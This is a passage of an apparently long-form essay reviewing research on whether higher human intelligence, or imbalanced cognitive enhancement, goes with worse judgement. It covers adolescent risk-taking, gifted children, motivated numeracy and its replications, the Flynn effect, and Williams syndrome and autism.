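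Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues (2021) note in *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* that teenagers do not consistently take more risks than adults in the laboratory, where everyone has the same opportunities. *Social Contexts Requiring Adjudication Self- and Peer-Interest Differentially Alter Risk Preferences* found no difference between ages when a choice affected only the person making it. Romer and colleagues report that children gamble the most and adults the least when they know the odds, as in a choice between a certain $2 and an even chance of $4 or nothing.

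Teenagers are more willing than adults to accept a gamble when they don't know the odds, but this can be good judgement. An adult who takes a certain $3 instead of an unknown chance of $10 gets less on average if the chance is above 30 per cent. Trying uncertain things also helps teenagers learn, as *The connecting brain in context* argues. Some teenagers put a lot of effort into finding ways to drink or have sex. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* warns against automatically treating such behaviour as a failure of self-control, because they may have planned it.

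Culture also affects the age at which people commit crimes. In *Age and its relation to crime in Taiwan and the United States*, Steffensmeier, Zhong and Lu (2017) tested an influential 1983 theory that crime peaks sharply in adolescence in every society. Involvement in crime peaks in the middle to late teens in the United States, but most crimes in Taiwan peak in the late 20s or early 30s, according to Penn State's *Teen brains may not be as hardwired for crime as previously thought*. A difference in brain development is unlikely to explain a gap of about ten years. An imbalance in the brain may still make teenagers more vulnerable, but whether they commit crimes seems to depend heavily on the society around them.

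### Gifted children

Parents and teachers of gifted children often describe a different gap. In 1991 a group of American educators and parents proposed defining giftedness as asynchronous development, meaning that a child's intellect develops faster than their emotions and physical skills. An eight-year-old might reason like a 12-year-old but have the handwriting and temper of other eight-year-olds. She might understand that her parents will die one day but be too young to cope with the thought.

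Early intelligence tests calculated IQ as mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so this child would have an IQ of 150. With the same IQ, she would have been two years ahead at four, and she is four years ahead at eight. The gap widens throughout childhood, even though her self-control is normal for her age and has not got worse. Any harm would come from the mismatch, for example because adults expect her to behave like a 12-year-old. If such harm were common, gifted children should have more emotional problems than others.

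On the whole, gifted children seem to have fewer mental health difficulties than other children. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, describes studies that used general measures of these difficulties. All the differences they found favoured the gifted, by about 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations. But there were only a few such studies, and an average could hide distress among the children whose intellectual ability is furthest ahead.

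### Mental health in very intelligent adults

The largest disagreement is about adults. For *High intelligence*, Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test. They concluded that a high IQ might be a risk factor for several mental disorders. Kinase Kolb said that 20 per cent of members had a diagnosed anxiety disorder, compared with just over 10 per cent of Americans (quoted in PsyBlog, *Why Smart People Are Prone To Mental Illness*).

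Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*. They used data from UK Biobank, a long-term health study whose volunteers joined between the ages of 40 and 69, to compare people whose general intelligence was at least two standard deviations above the British average with people closer to the average.

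| | Mensa survey | UK Biobank comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Very intelligent people | 3,715 | 16,137 |
| Compared with | National averages | 236,273 people in the same study |
| Anxiety disorders | About twice as common | Odds 31% lower |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | No separate figure | Odds 33% lower |
| Other mental disorders | More common | No significant difference |
| Allergies | More common | Odds 13% higher |

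Recruitment could explain much of the disagreement. People join Mensa only if they take an intelligence test and decide to apply, and Williams and colleagues point out that children often take these tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Suppose that 10 per cent of very intelligent people have an anxiety disorder, the same share as in the general population. If they are 2.25 times as likely as other very intelligent people to join Mensa, they will make up 20 per cent of its members. Intelligence would then have nothing to do with the excess. Members also received the questions by email, as Scientific American explains in *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent*, and those with health problems may have been more willing to answer.

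UK Biobank is also a biased sample, because its volunteers are healthier than the general population. Williams and colleagues think this should not affect the comparison, since they applied the same criteria to both groups. That is right only if illness deterred highly intelligent people from volunteering as much as it deterred everyone else. The data included too few people with autism, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to support firm conclusions about them.

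Both studies linked very high intelligence to allergies, though living in cities or having better access to doctors might explain this. In UK Biobank, the very intelligent group also had 93 per cent higher odds of being short-sighted. If very high intelligence has a drawback, these results give more reason to look for it in the eyes and immune system than in the emotions.

Intelligence itself may not protect people from anxiety. The very intelligent volunteers were also less likely to have been abused as children, and abuse might both lower test scores and cause distress later. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* partly addresses this problem by comparing brothers, who usually share a home. In its study of the whole male population, the risk of a mental disorder fell steadily as ability rose, with no increase at the very top, and the link held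 between brothers.

Bipolar disorder is the main exception. In the study of men, it had no strong link with ability. The review of gifted children cites two other studies, from New Zealand and Sweden, in which people of high ability were more likely to develop it as adults. The New Zealand study counted anyone with an IQ above 115, about one person in six, as having high ability, so its result may not apply to the exceptionally gifted. Genetic studies can look for such links without depending on who joins a society or answers a survey.

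None of these studies measured judgement directly. A person can be free of any disorder and still choose terrible business partners.

### People much stronger in one ability

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed very able young Americans into adulthood. It began in 1971 and covers more than 5,000 people, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Most took the SAT, a college entrance test, at about 12 or 13, several years earlier than usual. A test that hard can separate children who would all get top marks on a test designed for their age.

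They did very well by conventional standards. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* cites a finding that they earned doctorates at 50 times the rate of the general population. Some of this success may have come from special classes, or from growing up in families likely to enter a child in a talent search.

The study also lets researchers compare people with even and uneven abilities. Researchers measure unevenness as ability tilt, which is a person's mathematics score minus their verbal score. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of one person who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in language and another who scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200, but the first is far more able overall.

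The unevenness extends beyond school subjects. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* describes a study of 144 gifted 13-year-olds. Those gifted in mathematical reasoning did better on spatial and non-verbal tests, while those gifted in verbal reasoning did better on general knowledge.

Overall ability predicted income and education, while tilt predicted the field in which people succeeded, according to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*. People stronger in mathematics obtained more patents and degrees in science and engineering, and those stronger in language wrote more books and more often became journalists.

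We would expect this if people come to care about whatever they are good at, which Benson-Tilsen raised as a possible effect of enhancement. But the interest may have come first, since a child who loves puzzles gets more practice at mathematics. And someone who becomes a mathematician instead of a journalist has not obviously lost anything.

The results are reassuring about uneven ability, but only among people who are strong in everything. A 12-year-old who scores 600 in language on a test for 17-year-olds is not verbally weak in any ordinary sense. Someone with extraordinary mathematical ability and average verbal ability would be a better model of unbalanced enhancement, but patents and books would still be poor measures of that person's judgement.

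### A century of rising test scores

Whole populations have also become much better at intelligence tests. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek covered the years from 1909 to 2013. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* gives the worldwide gains as about 30 IQ points overall, 35 for fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and 25 for crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge). The overall gain is as large as the smaller of the two increases that Benson-Tilsen has in mind, but fluid intelligence rose 10 points more than crystallised intelligence.

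The size of that difference varies. Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann (2010), in *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, describe the gains as erratic across countries and kinds of ability. *To g or Not to g?*, which analyses an American study of twins aged 7 to 15, found gains in both fluid and crystallised ability, but the separate tests did not divide neatly between the two.

The rise in scores is unlikely to have been entirely a gain in intelligence. If it had been, the average person of 1909 would have had an IQ of about 70 by the standards of 2013. Many of the roughly 2 per cent of people who score below 70 today need help with everyday life, but half the population of 1909 plainly did not need such help.

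Flynn thought that people had learned to take abstract categories seriously. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use one to hunt the other, while a modern child says that both are mammals. The modern answer scores higher, but the old one also shows knowledge of dogs and rabbits. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that younger generations do better on the tests without necessarily being "smarter" in practice, and reports that some skills, such as rote calculation, have declined. Better food and less childhood disease may also have improved people's brains, but *It Runs in the Family* notes that no explanation has fully succeeded.

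Even if the gains were mostly a new habit of thought, they are relevant to unbalanced enhancement, because a drug or genetic change might also improve some kinds of thinking more than others. Nobody tested a representative sample of people for calibration or self-control in 1909, so we can only look for signs of better or worse judgement in how people have behaved since.

The evidence on whether judgement improved as test scores rose is mixed. Romer and colleagues report that American teenagers' use of tobacco, alcohol and marijuana has fallen since surveys began in 1975, and that use was lower in years when more of them thought these drugs were risky. The correlation was −0.83 for alcohol and −0.80 for cigarettes. This looks like good judgement, but health campaigns may explain the decline, and teenagers who don't smoke may be more willing to say that smoking is dangerous. The years of rising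 scores also included two world wars and the invention of nuclear weapons, though these may have happened because people had more power than their grandparents, not worse judgement.

Schooling, family size, medicine, policing and wealth all changed over the same century, and any of them could have affected judgement. Test scores also rose slowly, by about 0.3 points a year, so people had time to adapt their laws and customs. Society's stability under those conditions is weak evidence of what would happen if many people gained 30 points at once.

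In some countries test scores have stopped rising or begun to fall, which could allow a slightly better comparison. If higher scores had been damaging judgement, judgement should have started to recover in Denmark, where scores have fallen, relative to countries where they kept rising. But the reversal is recent, and researchers would still need a measure of judgement that meant the same thing in different countries and decades.

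## Tests of intelligence, bias and values in ordinary adults

Records of rising test scores include no matching measure of judgement, but psychologists can measure both ability and judgement in the same adults on the same day. They usually give them an intelligence test, or a shorter test of reasoning, and problems designed to provoke a particular error. If greater ability tended to destabilise judgement, high scorers should make more of these errors than low scorers.

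### Intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests measure only part of what makes someone a good thinker, and he uses the word "rationality" for the whole. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) define beliefs as rational if they correspond to the way the world is, and actions as rational if they are the best means to the person's goals. Intelligence helps with both, but so do thinking dispositions, such as a willingness to look for evidence against one's own opinion. Because an intelligence test gives people problems to solve, it doesn't measure whether they think hard when nobody has asked them to, which depends partly on these dispositions.

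Stanovich and West (2008) found in seven studies that many well-known thinking errors had no correlation with cognitive ability (*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*). In a further experiment, they found some errors that abler people did avoid. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* adds outcome bias to the errors unrelated to ability.

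| Error | Example | Less common in abler people? |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on red 70 per cent of the time because red comes up 70 per cent of the time | Yes |
| Belief bias | Accepting a faulty argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Anchoring | Letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate | Hardly |
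| Framing effect | Preferring meat labelled "75 per cent lean" to meat labelled "25 per cent fat" | Hardly |
| Sunk-cost effect | Sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | Hardly |
| Outcome bias | Calling a decision foolish because it turned out badly | Hardly |

The difference seems to depend on whether people can tell that there is something to work out. Someone who bets on red 70 per cent of the time wins 58 per cent of their bets, while someone who always bets on red wins 70 per cent. That looks like a mathematical problem, so people who are good at mathematics solve it. In the studies of framing, each person saw only one label. Anyone who saw both would realise that they describe the same meat, but a clever person who sees only one has no more reason than anyone else to stop and think. EVR, the patient who could not run his own life, also did well when an examiner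 set the question.

Even where ability helps, it does not help much. *Heuristics and biases* reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.45 between ability and sound answers, so ability accounts for at most about 20 per cent of the variation in how soundly people answer.

Poor measurement could explain part of this. If the true correlation between two traits is *ρ*, and the tests of them have reliabilities *a* and *b* (the correlation between one sitting and another), then researchers should observe a correlation of about

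*ρ√(ab)*.

Unreliable tests understate the correlation between intelligence and resistance to bias. If the true correlation were 0.6, an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.9 and a single trick question with a reliability of 0.3 would yield a correlation of only 0.31. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, found individual measures of 41 biases across 108 studies and concluded that some biases still need a reliable test. *Overemphasized "g"* argues that rationality can count as separate from intelligence only once its tests meet the same standards as intelligence tests.

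Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, reduced the noise by giving 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, then extracting what the tests of each had in common. The correlation between the two rose to 0.54, which still leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in rationality unexplained. Some of the rationality tests also had little in common with the others. *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a twin study by Timothy Bates, goes further and treats rationality as part of general ability.

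Part of this dispute is about how to define intelligence. Jonathan Baron, in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, counts open-mindedness and perseverance as parts of intelligence because they help people reach their goals in almost any task. By that definition, rational thinking is part of intelligence, though IQ scores are a poor measure of open-mindedness.

One short test predicts who will make these errors better than IQ does. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Most people think of 10p for the pen, but then the notebook would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The pen costs 5p. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that scores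 predicted errors even after they had allowed for intelligence. They think the test detects people who could work out the answer but settle for the first one that occurs to them. If so, an enhancement that improved people's reasoning without making them use it more often would leave many of these errors in place.

### Arguments for one's own side

Myside bias matters most here, because greater skill at arguing could make it more harmful. David Perkins and his colleagues asked people for arguments about public questions, such as whether more money would improve schools. People with higher IQs gave more arguments for their own side but no more for the other side. When an interviewer pressed people for objections to their own view, they thought of many more than they had volunteered, so the main problem was that they had not looked for them.

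The one-sided search model depends on this assumption about able people, but the evidence for it is mixed. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) review several ways of measuring myside bias, including tasks in which people list arguments, and conclude that its size has very little relation to intelligence. Abler people are more one-sided in Perkins's results, but about as one-sided as everyone else in the later ones.

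Clever people are not much better at noticing their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to students and asked how prone they and other students were to each. Most students thought that others were more biased than they were. Abler students were no less likely to think so, and if anything slightly more likely. Ability does protect against some errors, so they could have been right, but students who considered themselves less biased did no better when the researchers tested them on the same biases.

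### The skin-cream and gun-control tables

The best-known evidence that ability makes myside bias worse comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and a small table to interpret. For some people, the table showed the results of a trial of a new skin cream. They did not see the last column shown here.

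| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who did not. The right answer was worse, because a smaller share of users than of non-users got better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One was to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse. The other was to compare those 223 with the 107 non-users who got better, which ignores the fact that more people used the cream than went without it. Of the participants, 59 per cent answered wrongly, which is worse than guessing.

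Other people saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for rising and falling crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants in each group, so that the right answer was sometimes that the ban went with less crime and sometimes with more.

Numerate people read the skin-cream table better, and politics made no difference. In the gun-control version, people were more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. The difference was 45 percentage points among people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and 25 points among those who had answered three. Numeracy therefore seemed to increase the bias by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

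Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people use their skill selectively. If their first impression of a problem gives a welcome answer, they accept it and get the problem wrong. If the answer is unwelcome, they look harder and find the mistake. Less numerate people may want to find the mistake just as much, but can't. This explanation applies only to problems where the first impression is misleading, since otherwise there is no mistake to find.

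Even in this experiment, more numerate people read the table more accurately among both conservatives and liberals, but their advantage was much larger when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate conservatives did 21 points better than less numerate ones when the answer suited them and 3 points better when it did not. For liberals, the figures were 32 and 11 points.

People who get better at interpreting studies can still end up with a less accurate view of the evidence as a whole if they improve more on studies that support their views. Suppose five studies support a person's view and five oppose it, and that anyone who misreads a study takes it to show the opposite. A less numerate person who reads 50 per cent of the supporting studies and 25 per cent of the opposing ones correctly will think, on average, that 6.25 of the ten support them. A more numerate person who reads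 77 per cent and 32 per cent correctly makes fewer mistakes but will think that 7.25 do. The overestimate is *5(c − u)* studies, where *c* and *u* are the shares of supporting and opposing studies read correctly, so it grows with the gap between them even if both shares rise.

Kahan and colleagues do not regard this as stupidity, because a belief can serve someone's goals without being true. One person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but that person could lose the trust of friends and neighbours by disagreeing with them. If this is right, the harm falls mainly on society, because people who each reason in the way that suits them cannot agree on the facts.

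### Attempts to repeat the finding

Researchers have repeatedly found the political bias, but usually not the extra bias among numerate people. Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure to find the extra bias in 2017. A guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website, *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters reported finding the extra bias again in a new sample, and argued that a fair test needed a large sample of typical Americans.

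In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues in Sweden published one of the larger tests that followed, a replication with 3,000 people. They registered their methods and analysis in advance and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, list this study among the failures to replicate, while others call its results mixed.

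Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered the objection about samples by testing 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. Numeracy helped them by almost the same amount whether the answer suited them or not (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110).

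On gun control alone, the less numerate half showed a bias of 19 points and the more numerate half a bias of about 2. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though it could be due to chance (P = 0.089). Because participants were divided among five topics, about 470 would have seen the gun-control table, slightly fewer than in the original experiment. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a general effect than against one specific to gun control.

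Other results are harder to classify. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) showed 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates. The estimated bias was 15 points among more numerate people and 4 among less numerate ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.073). Among people who could earn a dollar for a correct answer, the figures were 9 and −1, a significant difference (P = 0.023). The dollar did not improve overall accuracy. The political bias appeared only when people took the numeracy test after seeing the table, which is hard to explain if the bias reflects a stable habit of mind.

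Part of the bias may come from what people already believe, whatever their political loyalties. Someone who has read a lot about guns may doubt a table that contradicts the rest of it. That doubt would be reasonable if participants had been asked whether gun control works, but they were asked only what the table showed. When Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for prior beliefs, political identity still made a difference of about 8 points.

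Yu and Opfer gave the original problems to 1,000 Americans. Numeracy did not significantly increase bias when they grouped people by politics, but it did when they grouped them by their prior beliefs, even for the skin cream, about which few people can have had strong feelings. The analysis was unplanned, and more numerate people did worse than others whenever the right answer was "decrease", including for the skin cream. Neither better reasoning nor political loyalty would produce that pattern, so the result needs repeating.

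In other experiments, numerate people were fairer. Chung and colleagues cite one in which more numerate people were more willing to accept data from the opposing party. Thérèse Lind and colleagues found in Sweden that numeracy protected people against bias when they judged the effects of taking in refugees. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that numerate people were better at telling two made-up studies apart, but could not determine whether they favoured their own side less.

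The balance of evidence is now against the claim that numeracy generally makes political bias worse, although *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) calls the science "hardly settled". *From political to democratic sophistication*, a review from December 2025, still concludes that people who know a lot about politics are especially prone to motivated reasoning. But political knowledge is different from numeracy, and these people may care more about which side wins.

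The large American study is also evidence against the idea that ability removes the bias. If numeracy helps equally with welcome and unwelcome answers, the gap in accuracy between them stays the same however numerate people are. This matches what Stanovich and his colleagues say about myside bias in general.

### Making the problem easier

Giving people the result of a calculation is a crude substitute for making them better at calculating. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) showed people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism, then showed them the same table again with some help. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

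Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, used simpler tables with more obvious differences, and people did better but remained almost as biased. They still had to realise that they should compare proportions. Percentages make that step unnecessary, and it is hard to misjudge which of two percentages, such as 75 and 84, is larger.

This suggests that a large gain in ability might have a different effect from a small one. Someone who needs effort to do the calculation can still skip it and accept a tempting first impression, but someone who saw the percentages as soon as they looked at the table would not form that impression. This would help only with questions that a calculation can settle. A person who saw at once that a study contradicted their view could still look for faults in its methods, and a more able person might find more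 of them.

### Ability and the wish to be right

If people don't always use their mental ability, it should help most those who want to use it. Tomas Ståhl and Jan-Willem van Prooijen tested this in 2018 with beliefs that lack good evidence, such as belief in telepathy or conspiracies. They measured how well people reasoned and how much they cared about basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. In the first study, better reasoners held fewer unfounded beliefs, but only if they strongly valued being rational. The second study only partly replicated this result, finding it for paranormal beliefs but not for conspiracy theories. The effect seemed to come from general ability rather than a taste for careful thinking.

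In these studies, reasoning well without caring about evidence gave no protection but did no obvious harm. It may do harm on political questions. According to *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, more reflective liberals are more worried about climate change than other liberals, while more reflective conservatives are less likely than other conservatives to accept the scientific consensus. Such surveys cannot show that anyone reasoned unfairly, because the views of two people who think carefully about different newspapers will also diverge. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) found that basic knowledge of science predicted people's beliefs about scientific questions more consistently than anything else it examined.

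Reflective people may also gather evidence better. Dolan (2026), in *Conservatives and liberals tend to engage in different evidence-gathering strategies*, describes a study in which reflective people were more likely to look for full statistics, while more intuitive people tended to focus on single figures. In the skin-cream problem, looking for full statistics means comparing the two rows instead of stopping at 223.

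### Patience and self-control

Delay discounting is the tendency to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, and psychologists often use it to measure patience. In 2008 Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between delay discounting and intelligence, so more intelligent people tended to be more patient. With a correlation of that size, a person with an IQ of 130 would typically be more patient than about 68 per cent of people. This is the opposite of what we would expect if higher intelligence reduced self-control, but the link is weak enough that many very intelligent people are impatient.

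The link between intelligence and patient choices may also have little to do with temptation. Someone who takes $50 today instead of $60 in a month is turning down interest of 20 per cent a month, or almost 800 per cent a year. An intelligent person may notice this and wait, while feeling just as tempted. They may also be richer and need the $50 less urgently. Delay discounting also differs from present bias, because a person can prefer early rewards without changing their mind as the date approaches. The result is good evidence that intelligent people make more patient choices about money, but weaker evidence that they have more self-control.

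### Cooperation and exploitation

A cleverer person might use their ability to take advantage of others. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested a version of this idea in experiments published in 2019. They grouped people by scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain immediately by betraying a partner who cooperates.

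Suppose two players each earn 48 points in a round if both cooperate and 25 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50. If there is always a 75 per cent chance of another round, the game lasts four rounds on average, so two players who keep cooperating can each expect 192 points. A player who defects in the first round earns 2 points more in that round, but if the partner then refuses to cooperate again, the defector earns 23 fewer in every later round and can expect a total of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

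At first the groups cooperated about equally often, but cooperation then rose in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. This was partly because less intelligent players made more mistakes in following their own strategies, and a single unintended betrayal could end a profitable partnership. When the game was likely to end soon, which made cooperation less profitable, the groups behaved similarly.

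Higher intelligence therefore led people to behave better when doing so benefited them. This is useful, because much of ordinary life consists of repeated dealings with the same people, but it is not evidence of kindness. The same foresight would let a clever person see when betrayal was worthwhile. Persson and Savulescu feared people who could do enormous harm in one act and would not need to worry about future dealings.

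Research on antisocial personality traits tests this more directly. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (the tendency to manipulate people for personal gain). However, these traits were measured by questionnaires, which a clever and dishonest person could answer falsely.

If intelligence and psychopathy are unrelated, raising everyone's intelligence would not change the number of psychopaths, but it would make each of them more capable.

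Higher intelligence is associated with somewhat stronger feelings about political opponents. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* found that abler liberals expressed more hostility towards groups on the other side and more favour towards their own, in data from both 2012 and 2016. Among conservatives, the pattern was clear only in 2012. The paper's preferred explanation is that abler people are better at recognising which groups agree with them. If so, they may be applying the same values as other people with better information about who shares them, though the result would be more division.

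Wisdom also seems largely separate from intelligence, as the low correlations between the two suggested. In 2013 Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked 241 American adults to discuss social conflicts, then rated whether they recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other points of view and looked for compromise. People who did so were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, while intelligence was not linked to either. If wise reasoning contributes to a good life, raising IQ alone may fail to deliver much of what people hope to gain from it.

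### From differences between people to changes within one

These studies compare different people, and a difference between people can be the opposite of what happens when one person changes. A typist who types 90 words a minute may make fewer mistakes than one who types 40, because the faster typist has practised more. But either would make more mistakes if they tried to type 20 per cent faster without more practice. Similarly, intelligent people could be more patient than others even if a sudden rise in intelligence made a person less patient.

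Enhancement would not reproduce a link between intelligence and another trait if the link came from a shared cause. For example, good schools and a calm home may make a child both more intelligent and more patient, but a drug that raised only intelligence would not add the patience. Naturally intelligent people have also had decades to adjust to their ability, unlike someone who has just taken such a drug.

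The choice of participants can also hide a benefit. Much of the research on bias used university students. Suppose that half of all young people are clever and half are careful, that the two traits are unrelated, and that a university admits anyone who has at least one of them. Half of its clever students will be careful, but all of its other students will be, because they could not have been admitted otherwise. A study at this university would find that clever students are less careful, even though the traits are unrelated in the population. If clever people were in fact slightly more careful, the same selection could hide or reverse the link.

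Experiments can avoid these problems by changing people's ability and measuring the effect on their judgement. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, did this on a small scale. One group practised estimating and adding quantities without counting them, while another practised a spatial memory task. The arithmetic practice improved numeracy and made people's judgements of risk more consistent. The gain was modest and in a closely related skill, and consistent judgements can still be wrong, but in this study raising an ability improved judgement.

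## Genetic evidence on traits that accompany intelligence

Genetic differences can change mental ability far more than training or drugs do, and a few of them affect some abilities much more than others. They also act from conception, so the rest of the mind develops with their effects already present.

### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of about 25 genes on chromosome 7. Their average IQ is 50 to 60, and they usually do better on verbal tests than on non-verbal ones, according to *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?* They speak fluently but struggle to copy a simple pattern of blocks, and as children they show little fear of strangers.

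Yudkowsky used the syndrome as a warning about enhancement, relying on an explanation by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon noted that the back of the cortex is unusually small in these patients, while the frontal lobes are close to normal size. He argued that frontal signals therefore carry too much weight and direct attention to words and people, so patients get plenty of practice at speech and are strongly drawn to strangers. If this is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions can distort a mind even when neither is larger than normal, and enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might have a similar effect.

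Later research on language weakens this explanation by suggesting that people with Williams syndrome may have no exceptional verbal ability to explain. Landau and Ferrara (2013), in *Space and language in Williams syndrome*, compare people with the syndrome to typical children of different ages. They propose that development in the syndrome is very slow and largely stops in adolescence, at about the level of a child of four to six. Skills that typical children master early therefore reach an adult level. For example, people with the syndrome easily recognise a chair from a familiar angle, but have as much trouble as a four-year-old with a stool seen from below. Their language seems strong because children learn most grammar by five or six. People with the syndrome understand that a cat who "won't get a fish or milk" gets neither, but many never fully master some kinds of passive sentence.

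This hypothesis does not explain everything. Some people with the syndrome read as well as others their age, and their vocabulary may keep growing throughout life. Most of the evidence also comes from testing different people at different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up.

Williams syndrome also appears to affect the frontal lobes. *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (Wilder, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) examined tissue from part of the area that surgeons damaged in EVR. In five adults with Williams syndrome, neurons were 17 per cent less dense in the upper layers than in five matched adults (P = 0.046), and glia, the cells that support neurons, were about twice as dense. The sample is tiny, but earlier work had also found fewer neurons in neighbouring areas. In brain scans, people with the syndrome also showed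 less frontal activity when they had to hold back a response.

These findings suggest that frontal signals are too weak, which is nearly the reverse of Deacon's account. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes two explanations of the patients' sociability. One is that the frontal lobes fail to restrain the wish to approach people. The other involves the amygdala, which helps the brain respond to threats. According to Wilder and colleagues, the amygdala in these patients reacts less than usual to threatening faces but more to threatening scenes, which may be why patients who trust strangers are often very anxious about other things. A scanning study cited in *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume* found weaker connections between the amygdala and the frontal cortex just above the eyes, so both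 explanations may be partly right.

Williams syndrome illustrates well a strong social drive without enough restraint, but it is a poor example of enhancement because it results from a loss of genes and impairs most abilities.

### Autism as imbalanced intelligence

Autism might be a closer match, because many of the common genetic variants that slightly raise the chance of autism are also associated with higher intelligence. Yet autistic people have a below-average IQ as a group. *A Study on the Peak‐to‐Valley Characteristics of Intellectual Structure in Low‐Functioning Children* cites American data in which 37.9 per cent of autistic eight-year-olds had an intellectual disability.

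The biologist Bernard Crespi offers a solution to this paradox. He argues that general intelligence rises when all its components improve together, but that overall performance may fall when only some improve, because the parts may then work badly together. In *Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* (2016), he proposes that much of the risk of autism comes from high but imbalanced intelligence of this kind.

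His evidence is that autistic people share many characteristics with highly intelligent people. On average they have larger brains, sharper senses and more focused attention, and they are better at finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated picture. Connections within brain regions seem to be stronger than usual, and those between distant regions weaker. A region that processes sights or sounds might then work extremely well, but the rest of the brain might not make full use of its output.

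Crespi also points to a trade-off in the general population, where people who are better at mentally rotating images tend to be worse with words than others of the same general intelligence. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing people with the same overall score partly guarantees this result. If two people both average 100 on two tests, whoever does better on the first must do worse on the second. The effect is smaller with dozens of tests, but it does not disappear.

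Autistic people's judgement does not seem worse in every respect. Crespi cites studies in which they made more deliberate decisions, were less prone to some common biases and did better than others on the Iowa gambling task. He adds that slow, careful decisions can be a disadvantage in conversation, which requires quick responses. If autism does involve imbalance, it may therefore impair social life more than judgement about cards or money.

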